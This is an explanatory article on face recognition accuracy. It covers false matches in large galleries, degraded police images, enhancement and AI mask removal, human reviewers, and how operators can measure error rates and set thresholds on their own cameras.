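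IJB-S is an older test with 202 people, filmed by surveillance cameras at different heights and distances on a US Defense Department site. The gallery holds good photographs of them. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) lists published results in which the right person ranked first in 50.2% to 73.0% of searches. The best result came from a transformer trained with the ArcFace loss, and a conventional ArcFace network reached 69.3%. Even the best network therefore ranked the wrong person first in 27% of searches, although the gallery held only 202 people.

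### The chance of a false match in a search

In a search, the comparison with each stranger in the gallery avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N strangers avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a gallery of 10,000 strangers, this is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

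| Strangers in the gallery | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | FMR of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The comparisons in a real search are not independent because they all use the same probe image, and a blurred probe may match many strangers at once. Suppose a tenth of probes have a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have a rate of zero. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, so a search of 10,000 strangers gives one false match on average. But only about 10% of searches produce any false matches, and those produce about ten each.

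The formula can also give too low a figure if its false match rate was measured on random pairs of good photographs. The rate for the people and images in the search may be far higher, especially for groups with high false match rates, such as the African American women in the mugshot tests.

An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but with poor images this also rejects many genuine matches. Keeping the chance of a false match at 1% among 10,000 strangers requires a false match rate of 1 in a million. At that rate, and with all frames weighted equally, Tu and colleagues' ArcFace network accepted 78.8% of genuine comparisons on IJB-C but only 8.5% on BRIAR.

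### MegaFace and a million distractors

This problem was hard to predict from LFW scores. In 2016, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, in *The MegaFace Benchmark*, tested how accuracy changes as a gallery grows. For each probe photograph, they placed one other photograph of the same person among up to a million Flickr photographs of other people. With the full million, algorithms that scored above 95% on LFW ranked the right person first for only 35% to 75% of probes.

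Google ran a newer version of FaceNet, trained on more than 500 million photographs. It identified 70.5% of the celebrity probes and 74.6% of the probes from a collection of people photographed at different ages. The other neural networks identified between 12% and 53% of the probes from the age collection, so testing with a large gallery showed differences between the networks that did not appear on LFW.

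Verification accuracy hardly changed between 10,000 and a million distractors, because the false match rate applies to each comparison.

MegaFace's results are now mainly of historical interest. Deng and colleagues later found many wrong labels in the test, and removing them raised ArcFace's score from 81% to 98%. Some of the errors in 2016 were therefore probably due to wrong labels.

### Larger galleries with surveillance probes

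Surveillance images are harder to match against a larger gallery. In Cheng and colleagues' watch-list tests, FaceNet found 55.0% of the people it should have found on a list of 100 and 12.7% on a list of 3,000, both at a false alarm rate of 30%. The network used for the shorter list was trained on less surveillance footage, so the amount of training footage does not explain the drop.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They kept the IJB-S surveillance probes the same and added strangers from another dataset to the gallery:

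| People in the gallery | Right person ranked first | Right person found at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 43.7% |
| 5,202 | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 38.0% |

The share of probes with the right person ranked first fell by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in gallery size. If this trend continued, the share would be a little above 30% in a gallery of a million. The real figure could be lower, because strangers from another dataset may be easier to reject than people photographed in the same place with the same cameras.

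Large galleries reduce accuracy much less when both photographs are good. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST test in which a leading system compared border photographs with a gallery of 12.4 million visa photographs and missed only 0.13% of the people it should have found.

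## How do the models perform on poor images in police searches?

On a poor image, a model usually gives the right person a lower score. Search software that applies a fixed threshold then tends to return no candidates, while software that always lists its best candidates more often puts the wrong person at the top.

Police often search with frames from security cameras, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest. *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2026) cites a 2024 count by the Innocence Project, a US group that works to free wrongly convicted people. The count includes at least seven confirmed misidentifications through face recognition, six of them involving Black people.

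### A line-up of look-alikes

In a police line-up, an eyewitness sees the suspect among people who look similar, so that the suspect doesn't stand out. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, built a similar test for FaceNet and ArcFace. Each six-face line-up contained another photograph of the person in the probe and five decoys. The decoys were the people whose embeddings, as computed by the network under test, were closest to that person's. The network succeeded if it gave the right person the highest score.

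On real photographs, FaceNet succeeded in 73.1% of line-ups and ArcFace in 82.7%. On computer-generated faces of 8,000 invented people, FaceNet succeeded in 75.5% and ArcFace in 95.6%. Picking at random among six faces would succeed 16.7% of the time.

Norman and colleagues describe these results as a drop from published accuracies of 95% to 99%, but those come from pair tests such as LFW, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The line-up would be harder than a pair test even with random decoys. A network that scores the right person above one random stranger 99% of the time would score that person above five random strangers only about 95% of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

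The five decoys were also chosen using the same embeddings that scored the line-up, so almost everyone else in the collection should score lower than they do. Outscoring them is therefore about as hard as ranking first in a search through thousands of people. This also makes the 16.7% baseline misleading, because a network with random scores would rarely rank the correct person above its own five highest-scoring strangers.

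When Norman and colleagues replaced the closest decoys with less similar people, FaceNet's accuracy on the synthetic faces rose from 75.5% to 94.9%. The choice of decoys alone can therefore change accuracy by about as much as the reported drop.

FaceNet's score may be too high, because the real photographs came from CASIA-WebFace, which David Sandberg also used to train one of his public FaceNet models. If the researchers used that model, it had already learned to separate these people and would probably do worse on strangers. ArcFace's score may be too low. The researchers gave both networks a tight 160×160-pixel crop and describe no alignment step, which does not suit ArcFace.

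In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025), two of the researchers repeated the test with a much larger part of CASIA-WebFace. ArcFace scored 89.5% and FaceNet 73.0%. ArcFace ranked the right person among the top four of the six in 98.6% of line-ups, and FaceNet did so in 95.8%, so most failures were near misses. Norman and Farid now describe LFW verification as a fundamentally different and easier task.

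### Low light, turned heads and covered faces

With synthetic faces, Norman and colleagues could change one feature of the probe at a time:

| Probe | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic line-ups | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Low light | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| Head turned more than 30° | 70.5% | 93.8% |
| Dark glasses, a mask or both | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| All three | 63.1% | 88.4% |

The three changes together raised FaceNet's error rate from 24.5% to 36.9%. ArcFace's error rate rose proportionally more, from 4.4% to 11.6%. The FaceNet figures are based on a starting score of 75.5%, not the 73.1% given in the paper, which is FaceNet's score on real photographs.

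Low light made almost no difference to accuracy, perhaps because the rendered scenes lacked the noise and motion blur of real night-time footage. The researchers also tested blur, low resolution, noise and compression directly, and their published curves show that accuracy generally fell as the probe image got worse.

Every line-up included the right person, so these figures don't measure how often a system would identify the wrong person when the suspect isn't in the database.

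### Searching for degraded faces

Cuellar and colleagues tested searches for people who were not in the gallery, the set of images being searched. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, an image generator, and used FairFace to label each by race and sex. For each run, they drew a gallery of 167 faces and 167 probes, the images to search for. The gallery included 83 of the people in the probes but not the other 84. They repeated this 256 times, using ArcFace from the DeepFace library with its recommended threshold. They also set the library to process images in which it found no face, so the results include detection failures.

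The researchers changed one property of the probe images at a time: contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle or resolution. They measured the false alarm rate for people who are not in the gallery and the miss rate, which here is the share of searches that fail to return a person who is in the gallery.

Low resolution raised the miss rate most. Blur, brightness and contrast had smaller but sizeable effects, and head angle mattered less. The false alarm rate was highest near normal image quality and generally fell as the images got worse, especially with strong blur and low brightness. At the library's threshold, false alarms were much more common than misses. The paper shows the rates only as curves.

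The miss rate is low partly because each probe of an enrolled person was an edited copy of that person's gallery image. In a police search, the probe and gallery photographs would differ in age, expression, camera and lighting even without blur or darkness. The experiment can show how much harm a given edit does, but its miss rates underestimate those in real searches.

The brightness test has another flaw. To darken an image, the software subtracted up to 100 from each pixel's brightness and then removed the minus sign from any negative result. Subtracting 100 turned a pixel of 90 into 10, but a darker pixel of 20 into 80. At the strongest settings, deep shadows came out lighter than the areas around them, which doesn't happen in a real dark photograph. This reversal may have caused some of the errors.

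### Why the 2025 and 2026 versions disagree

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that false positives were much rarer than misses. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. The 2026 version reports that false positives are more common than misses.

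The main reason is that the earlier version calculated the false positive rate per comparison, while the later one calculates it per search. A search of this gallery makes 167 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a false match rate of 1% would mean that about 81% of searches for people who are not in the gallery return at least one stranger. The rate per search matters more to an investigator, who sees the list a search returns.

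The 2025 version called face recognition a valuable investigative tool if properly validated and regulated. It argued that the technology was more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on poor images. It cited published false positive rates of 0.0001% for face recognition on good photographs, 0.1% for fingerprints and 1.01% for firearms, but the studies behind these rates used different tasks and materials. The 2026 version omits the earlier conclusion and warns against direct comparisons between forensic disciplines.

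### Why did false alarms peak on good images?

Cuellar and colleagues suggest that a clear probe gets higher scores against everyone in the gallery, including strangers. Degrading the probe removes detail that it shares with other clear photographs, so its scores fall and fewer strangers reach the threshold.

The peak was high because the library's threshold was permissive, as the researchers point out. The generator may also have raised it, because the researchers used a setting that pulls each face towards the generator's average face. This makes the faces less varied and probably harder to tell apart.

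In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They searched MORPH mugshots with an ArcFace network and found that blur and low resolution increased false positives. When they reduced the probe images from 224×224 to 28×28 pixels, the top candidate was the wrong person in more than 10% of searches for women.

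The two studies define a false positive differently. In Bhatta and colleagues' test, the right person was always in the gallery, and the software returned the top candidate without applying a threshold. Blur and low resolution lowered the right person's score but hardly changed the highest score among strangers. For example, if the right person's score falls from 0.70 to 0.25 while the highest stranger's score stays at 0.30, a system that always returns its top candidate will return the stranger, while a system with a threshold of 0.40 will return nobody.

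In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (2026), Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues measured this effect on mugshots of Black men. They set a threshold using good photographs and kept it for degraded probes. On the worst probes, the system accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery and rejected nearly everyone who wasn't. These probes were 14 pixels wide, with about 5 pixels between the eyes. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites US forensic guidance that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes.

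Lowering the threshold for poor images would recover some matches, but an operator can't know the right value for each new image. Pangelinan and colleagues therefore tried a method without a threshold. They ran each search with ten AdaFace networks that differed only in their starting weights, and accepted the top candidate only if all ten agreed. The gallery held 12,926 men with one photograph each:

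| Probe | All ten agree, person in the gallery | All ten agree, person absent |
|---|---|---|
| Original mugshot | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| 18×18 pixels | 78.1% | 3.6% |
| 14×14 pixels | 27.7% | 1.9% |

When the person was in the gallery and all ten networks agreed on a candidate, they were right at least 97% of the time. But the networks can also agree when the person isn't in the gallery. If only one in ten of the people searched for were in the gallery, about 40% of the candidates they agreed on for the 14-pixel probes would be wrong.

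### Differences by race and sex

In Cuellar and colleagues' 2026 results, false alarms were often most common for Black people, particularly Black women, and least common for white men. As the images got worse, these gaps narrowed because false alarms fell for everyone, but the gaps in miss rates widened. White women had especially high miss rates in blurred images and in images with changed contrast, Black men had fairly high miss rates in dark images, and low resolution affected Black and Asian people most.

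The faulty darkening may partly explain the result for Black men, because it reverses more of the shading in faces that are already dark. In the 2025 version, Asian and Black women generally had the highest miss rates. The 2026 comparison is more reliable because its galleries had equal numbers from each group, while the 2025 galleries roughly followed the racial make-up of the US population.

On Bhatta and colleagues' degraded mugshots, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African American and white people. They also point out that a fair comparison needs the same number of people from each group.

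Norman and colleagues' line-ups did not meet this condition. FaceNet scored 81.0% on white people, 76.0% on Black people and 74.1% on everyone else. But only 208 of the people were Black, compared with 1,659 who were white and 5,633 others. The largest group had the most potential look-alikes, which may explain its low score. The result for Black people is uncertain by about six points either way. ArcFace scored between 95.5% and 96.6% on all three groups.

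### Does enhancing the image help?

Enhancement software can turn a blurred face into a sharp one, but it has to invent the missing detail, so the result may look convincing and still resemble the wrong person. *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement* (Norman and Farid, 2024) tested whether enhancement helps recognition. In a later summary of the work, the researchers said that a better-looking image does not reliably improve matching.

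Norman and Farid's 2025 paper tested three programs on the larger set of line-ups. NextFace builds a three-dimensional model of a face and turns it to the front, CFR-GAN generates a front view directly, and CodeFormer sharpens faces. They processed the six faces in each line-up and left the image being searched for unchanged:

| Processing | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
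| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace and CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| CFR-GAN and CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| CFR-GAN and CodeFormer, selected line-ups only | 92.8% | 84.4% |

Every program lowered accuracy when the researchers applied it to all line-ups. CFR-GAN and CodeFormer together corrected 31.9% of ArcFace's failures, which raised its accuracy by about three percentage points. But they also made ArcFace fail on line-ups it had previously got right, which lowered its accuracy by about 15 points.

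Both figures in the last row, which suggest that selective use would solve this problem, seem to assume that the operator already knows which line-ups failed. Norman and Farid state this assumption for FaceNet. For ArcFace, they attribute the 92.8% to a program that predicts failures. Yet 92.8% is almost exactly what ArcFace would score if the software processed every failed line-up and no others (89.5% plus 31.9% of the remaining 10.5%), and the prediction program caught only about half of the failures. In the program's test on about 49,000 line-ups, the processing corrected 221 failures and caused 31 new ones, a gain of about 0.4 percentage points.

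Other studies report conflicting results for enhancement. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (2024) tested ArcFace, FaceNet and a third model, and found that CodeFormer made the evidence less reliable. Choosing the best frames from the video worked better. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports a gain of 55.4 percentage points from enhancement, but it tested good LFW photographs that were degraded for the study, so the gain may not carry over to real footage.

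NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) describes a search using an image from a security camera. The original image returned the right person's mugshot with a low score, but after the image was enhanced, the mugshot no longer appeared in the candidate list. NIST advises extreme caution with such tools and says that if an agency uses one, its staff must compare each candidate with the original image.

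### Removing a mask with AI

In January 2026, after a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, social media users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask from a picture of the agent. They then ran a reverse image search on the result and accused a newspaper publisher who had nothing to do with the shooting.

In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested how well AI-unmasked faces match the real person. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to remove the masks from photographs of 91 US senators, then used ArcFace to compare the results with official portraits. The average similarity was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. In a separate set of ordinary photographs, the average was 0.71 for two images of the same person and 0.04 for images of two different people.

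| False match rate | Unmasked senators that failed to match |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% |
| 1 in a million | 52.3% |

For ordinary photographs, the estimated miss rate was below 0.01% at every threshold. The strictest thresholds are also estimates. Because 400 faces can't provide a million comparisons between strangers, the researchers fitted a bell curve to the scores they had and extended it.

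The result also varies by chance. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, the images' similarity to the portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. In their figures, a false match rate of 1 in a million corresponds to a threshold of about 0.42, so some of these images would match and others would not.

The study did not compare the masked photographs directly with the portraits, so it can't show whether removing the mask was worse than leaving it on. It also took its false match rates from real photographs, but an invented lower face might resemble some strangers more closely, which was the danger in the Minnesota case.

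Editing the gallery photographs may work better than inventing the features hidden in the probe. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports that digitally adding sunglasses to every gallery photograph recovered about 38% of the accuracy lost when the person in the probe wore dark sunglasses.

### Can people catch the false matches?

Police guidelines usually treat a match as a lead for a person to check. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well 801 untrained volunteers do this check. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of good photographs that a commercial algorithm had matched. Nine pairs showed different people, and three showed the same person.

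The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at looser thresholds (false match rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) and 21% of those that remain at stricter ones (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million). Pairs of strangers that pass a strict threshold also look more alike to people. The volunteers recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, so their checks would discard about a third of the correct leads.

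Strict thresholds leave fewer false matches after review, even though Edakoth and colleagues warn that they make human review less effective. In a million comparisons between strangers, a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with the volunteers' error rates would miss about 90 of them. A rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would miss two or three.

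Volunteers accepted the hardest false matches nearly twice as often for one of the four algorithms as for another. The researchers suggest choosing algorithms partly by how well people can catch their errors. However, each algorithm contributed only three pairs at each level of difficulty, so the differences may come from those particular faces, and testing more volunteers on the same pairs would not settle this.

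Police reviewers may do worse than these volunteers. They often work with poor images and a list of candidates they know the software has picked. Edakoth and colleagues hid the algorithm's decisions to avoid influencing the volunteers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier experiments in which people working with a simulated face recognition system did worse than the system alone, overturning its correct decisions and missing its errors.

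The order of a candidate list can also influence experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the software's first choice.

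## How can an operator test a model on its own images?

An operator can use public benchmarks to choose which models to try, but it needs photographs from its own cameras to set a threshold and measure the error rate. Checking a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 776 people. In practice it probably takes more than a thousand, because comparisons that involve the same person are not independent.

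### What carries over from public benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured this for 24 models with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests place the same n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places by which a model's rank differs between the tests. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1. The table compares MorphFace, one of the two best collections of generated faces, with the real benchmarks, averaged over all seven:

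| Measure | Rank correlation | Average difference in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 0.89 | 3.6 points |
| FNMR at a 1% FMR | 0.91 | 8.8 points |
| FNMR at a 0.1% FMR | 0.88 | 12.3 points |
| FNMR with no false matches | 0.79 | 23.8 points |

The order of the models stays mostly the same in the first three rows, but the error rates differ more as the threshold gets stricter. Part of the gap in the last row arises because avoiding every false match is much harder among the millions of comparisons in IJB-B and IJB-C than among 3,000 impostor pairs.

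Rankings at this strictest point also vary between real benchmarks, whose average correlations with one another range from 0.58 to 0.78. In a test with 3,000 impostor pairs, the threshold for no false matches depends on the highest-scoring pair, so one mislabelled photograph can change it.

Even with a correlation (ρ) of 0.9 between two tests, a typical model among the 24 moves about three places. The models ranged from small networks for mobile devices to large transformers, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when models differ widely in ability. An operator can therefore use a benchmark to rule out weak models, but should try several of the best on its own images.

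An operator also can't work out the error rate at a new site from a ranking. Suppose three models miss 1%, 2% and 4% of genuine pairs on a benchmark and 10%, 20% and 40% in a car park. The rank correlation is 1, but every model misses ten times as many genuine pairs in the car park.

### How NIST's results differ by type of image

NIST runs a continuing test of 1:1 face recognition software and reports the results by type of photograph. According to Neurotechnology, which sells such software, the test had six scenarios in October 2026, drawn from visa photographs, mugshots, border crossings and kiosks.

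One algorithm can rank quite differently across them. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* gives the places of an algorithm from the identity company Entrust in the update of January 2026:

| Photographs compared | Rank |
|---|---|
| Border and kiosk | 131st |
| Border and border | 146th |
| Visa and border | 178th |
| Visa and border, head turned at least 45° | 181st |

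Ranks exaggerate or hide differences in accuracy, depending on how close the models' scores are, so a drop of 50 places may mean only a few more errors. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leaders shifted across benchmarks in the September results and that differences between demographic groups persisted.

The most useful NIST result for an operator is the one for photographs most like its own, though even that may be too optimistic. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), which covers 1:N searches, attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. It states that accuracy declines without a dedicated photographic setup and quality checks, and documents this for webcam pictures and unconstrained "wild" images.

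NIST also tests only what developers submit, which is mostly commercial software. Someone who downloads FaceNet or ArcFace weights and adds a detector has a pipeline that NIST has probably never tested.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

The false match rate depends on the highest impostor scores, and small changes in the photographs can change these scores a lot. Suppose a developer sets a threshold using good portraits, for which impostor scores average 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.08 and genuine scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If both follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.298 gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

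An operator then installs the model at a staff entrance. The camera blurs faces slightly, the same wall appears behind everyone, and most of the staff are of similar age and background. The average impostor score rises to 0.04 and its standard deviation to 0.09, while the average genuine score falls to 0.50:

| Photographs | Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 0.298 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
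| Staff entrance | 0.298 | 1 in 480 | 4.6% |
| Staff entrance | 0.375 | 1 in 10,000 | 15% |

Keeping the old threshold produces 21 times as many false matches as intended. Raising it brings the false match rate back to the intended level, but the system then rejects about one in seven employees.

Tests of real models have found the same kind of shift, although real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly. Thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues took from earlier papers gave up to 5.4 times the intended false match rate when the software skipped the face crop. In tests with the DeepFace library, FaceNet's best distance threshold was about 1.2 on web photographs and 0.40 on surveillance images. NIST considers it desirable for a biometric algorithm's false match rate to stay stable when the data change. An operator can't assume that a downloaded model has this trait, and should set the threshold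 again after changing the camera, the detector, the crop or the model.

### Working out what each error costs

Before collecting photographs, the operator needs to decide what the system will do with a match and how much harm each type of error would cause. A staff door, for example, might have two possible thresholds. The looser one has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%, and the stricter one has rates of 1 in 10,000 and 3%. Impostors might make 100 out of 100,000 attempts to enter.

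With the looser threshold, the system admits 0.1 impostors on average and rejects 999 employees. The stricter threshold reduces the impostors to 0.01 but raises the rejections to 2,997. It prevents 0.09 false entries and adds 1,998 rejections, so it is worth using only if one false entry does more harm than about 22,000 rejections. That may be true for a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, but it is unlikely for an office canteen.

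The result depends heavily on how often impostors try. If they made 10,000 of the 100,000 attempts, one false entry would need to be only as harmful as about 200 rejections. An impostor who borrows a similar-looking colleague's badge also has a higher chance of getting in than the average false match rate.

For a search system, the operator should make the same calculation for each search, using the real size of the gallery and the share of searches for people who are not in it.

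### Collecting the photographs

The operator should take the test photographs with the cameras that the finished system will use, and process them with the same detector and crop. Each genuine pair should combine a photograph of the type the operator will store, such as a badge portrait, with one that the working camera takes on another day. Two frames from the same clip share lighting, expression and head position, which makes them too easy to match.

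Several sessions over a period of months would cover darkness, winter clothing, new haircuts and dirty lenses. If the stored photographs will stay in use for five years, the operator can ask participants for identity photographs that are already five years old instead of waiting for new ones to age.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that collecting face data typically requires participants' explicit informed consent and clearance from an ethics committee. Relying on consent introduces a bias, because volunteers may face the camera more readily than other people do. Filming them as they go about their normal work reduces this bias.

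Random impostor pairs should include every possible pair of participants. The operator should add a set of look-alikes, such as siblings and colleagues whom other people confuse. People or a different model should select this set, because one built from the tested model's own highest-scoring strangers will be harder for that model than for its competitors. The operator should report the look-alike results separately, because mixing them with random pairs gives a false match rate that applies to neither group.

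A test of a search system also needs participants who are missing from the gallery, to show how often the system returns a stranger.

The operator must count every photograph in which the detector finds no face. If this happens with a share a of probes, and the model rejects a share r of the genuine pairs that remain, the person at the camera fails with probability

a + (1 − a) × r

If detection fails on 4% of photographs and the false non-match rate (FNMR) on the rest is 5%, the total miss rate is 8.8%. A tester who drops the failed photographs would report only 5%. Checking a sample by hand would also show how often the detector picks a bystander's face instead of the subject's.

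### Setting the threshold on other people

The operator should divide the participants into two groups, with nobody in both, then set the threshold on one group and measure the errors on the other. The threshold is chosen to give the intended false match rate on the first group, so only a test on other people can show whether that rate holds.

The operator should then apply this one threshold to everyone and report the FMR and FNMR separately for each camera, for day and night, for short and long gaps between photographs, and for each demographic group. Average rates can look acceptable even when one camera hardly works after dark.

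To test a demographic group, an operator should draw the impostor pairs from within that group, where most of the difficult comparisons are. This requires many people in each group. A group of 100 people has 4,950 impostor pairs, so even a test with no false matches can show only that the false match rate is probably below about 1 in 1,650.

### How many people does the test need?

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different people. The rule of thirty, which asks for enough comparisons to expect 30 errors, then gives the minimum number of participants:

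| False match rate | Impostor pairs needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 246 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 776 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 2,450 |
| 1 in a million | 30 million | 7,747 |

Testing at a rate ten times as strict requires only about three times as many people, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. The group used to set the threshold should be as large as the test group, because the threshold depends on just as few high-scoring pairs. A test at 1 in 10,000 therefore needs 1,552 people across the two groups. Taking more photographs of the same people doesn't reduce this number, because it adds no new pairs of people.

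These are minimum numbers, because the rule assumes independent comparisons, and in a group of 776 each person takes part in 775 impostor pairs. If c is the correlation between the outcomes of two comparisons that share a person, the variance of the measured rate is larger than the rule assumes by a factor of

1 + 2(n − 2)c

Even a tiny correlation matters when n is large. Dai and colleagues' estimate of the effective number of comparisons in IJB-C implies a c of roughly 0.0006 at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, if one treats the benchmark as one comparison for each pair of people. With 776 people, that would nearly double the variance, making the 30 expected false matches equivalent to only about 16 independent ones. Getting the equivalent of 30 independent false matches would take about 1,200 people. Since c could be higher or lower at another site, this is only a planning figure.

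After the test, the operator can measure the uncertainty directly by resampling people:

1. Draw as many people as the test had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Rebuild all the pairs from the people drawn, leaving out any impostor pair that compares somebody with themselves.
3. Calculate the FMR and FNMR at the fixed threshold.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

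Resampling pairs instead of people treats the comparisons as independent and gives a range that is too narrow. Resampling also fails if the test had no false matches, since every repetition then gives zero. In that case the rule of three gives an upper limit, but it also assumes independent comparisons, so the limit is too low.

Measuring missed matches can require even more people. If the FNMR is 2% and each participant provides one genuine pair, an operator needs 1,500 people to expect 30 misses. Extra photographs of the same people do help here, but less than photographs of new people would, because the model tends to miss the same people repeatedly. With m pairs per person and a correlation c between their outcomes, the variance of the measured FNMR is 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be if all the pairs were independent. If c is 0.3, ten pairs from each of 776 people provide as much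 information as about 2,100 independent pairs, in which an operator would expect 42 misses.

### Letting the models label the photographs

Labelling thousands of faces by hand is slow, so Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, infer the labels from the scores of the systems they are testing. The method starts with approximate labels, which it gets by searching the web for recent photographs of each person on a list of names. Typically, between 20% and 80% of the faces found under a name belong to that person.

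Several face recognition services then score every pair of photographs under the same name. If 15 of 20 photographs show the same person, the scores among those 15 will be close to 1 and most others close to 0, so the 20×20 table of scores contains a block of 15 matching photographs. The table's largest eigenvalue roughly equals the size of the block, and its eigenvector shows which photographs are in it. Knott and colleagues keep a name only if each service finds exactly one block with an eigenvalue above 4, and they decide on each photograph by majority vote.

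Researchers tested five commercial services on photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes. The automatic labels agreed with human ones for about 99.5% of the celebrity photographs and 97.8% of the athlete photographs. Human labelling had taken 200 hours. The error rates based on automatic labels were slightly too low, but they were close to those based on human labels and led to the same conclusions about which services were better.

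The method tends to lose the hardest cases. It discards a name if the services can't group the person's photographs into one block, which is most likely to happen with people they recognise badly. It also keeps only photographs in which every service found exactly one face, so the error rates don't measure failed detections. This step reduced the 223,000 images from the athlete searches to 58,600.

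An operator could adapt the idea by using its entry log as approximate labels and combining the votes of several unrelated models. A person would then check only the ambiguous photographs, as Knott and colleagues suggest. This might work for good images taken at a door, but it would not work for poor surveillance images, because the models must already be accurate for the blocks to appear. Knott and colleagues rule out very low resolution, surgical masks, identical twins and extreme age differences.

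Their results also show that differences between demographic groups depend heavily on the photographs. On the celebrity photographs, the two most accurate services, Amazon's and Verigram's, had markedly higher error rates for Asian women. The pattern was different for the athletes, and Knott and colleagues think biases in the test data are probably the main cause. An operator therefore can't assume that group differences found in another test will hold at its own site.

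### Generated faces and quality scores

An operator can test models on generated faces without recruiting volunteers, and the best collections can help it shorten its list of models. But some collections are poor guides to performance on real photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested 12, including ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE. Although these two were designed for evaluation, their average rank correlations with real benchmarks were −0.52 and 0.03. Models that ranked higher on ControlFace10k therefore tended to rank lower on real benchmarks.

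Test images that look more like real photographs don't necessarily make a better test either. By a standard statistical measure, the CemiFace collection was closer to the real benchmarks than Vec2Face was, but its rank correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.87 for Vec2Face. The Vec2Face figure may be slightly too high, because two of the 24 models were trained on faces made by the same generator. None of these collections reproduces a particular operator's camera, lighting or staff, so an operator can't use them to set its threshold.

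Another shortcut is to run software that gives each photograph a quality score and to treat low-scoring photographs as likely failures. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, poor scores did not always predict matching failures. A recognition model can still match a photograph with a fault that the quality software penalises. A score also describes only one of the two photographs being compared, so a sharp portrait of somebody at 20 may still fail to match a sharp portrait of the same person at 60.

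Quality scores can help an operator decide when to ask someone for another photograph, but using them to remove difficult images from a test makes the results misleading. Suppose a model misses 50 of 1,000 genuine pairs, and a quality filter discards 100 pairs, including 20 of the misses. The FNMR falls from 5% to 3.3%. But if the system can't take another photograph, the 100 discarded pairs are failures too, and the total failure rate is 13%.

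### What London's rail trial can measure

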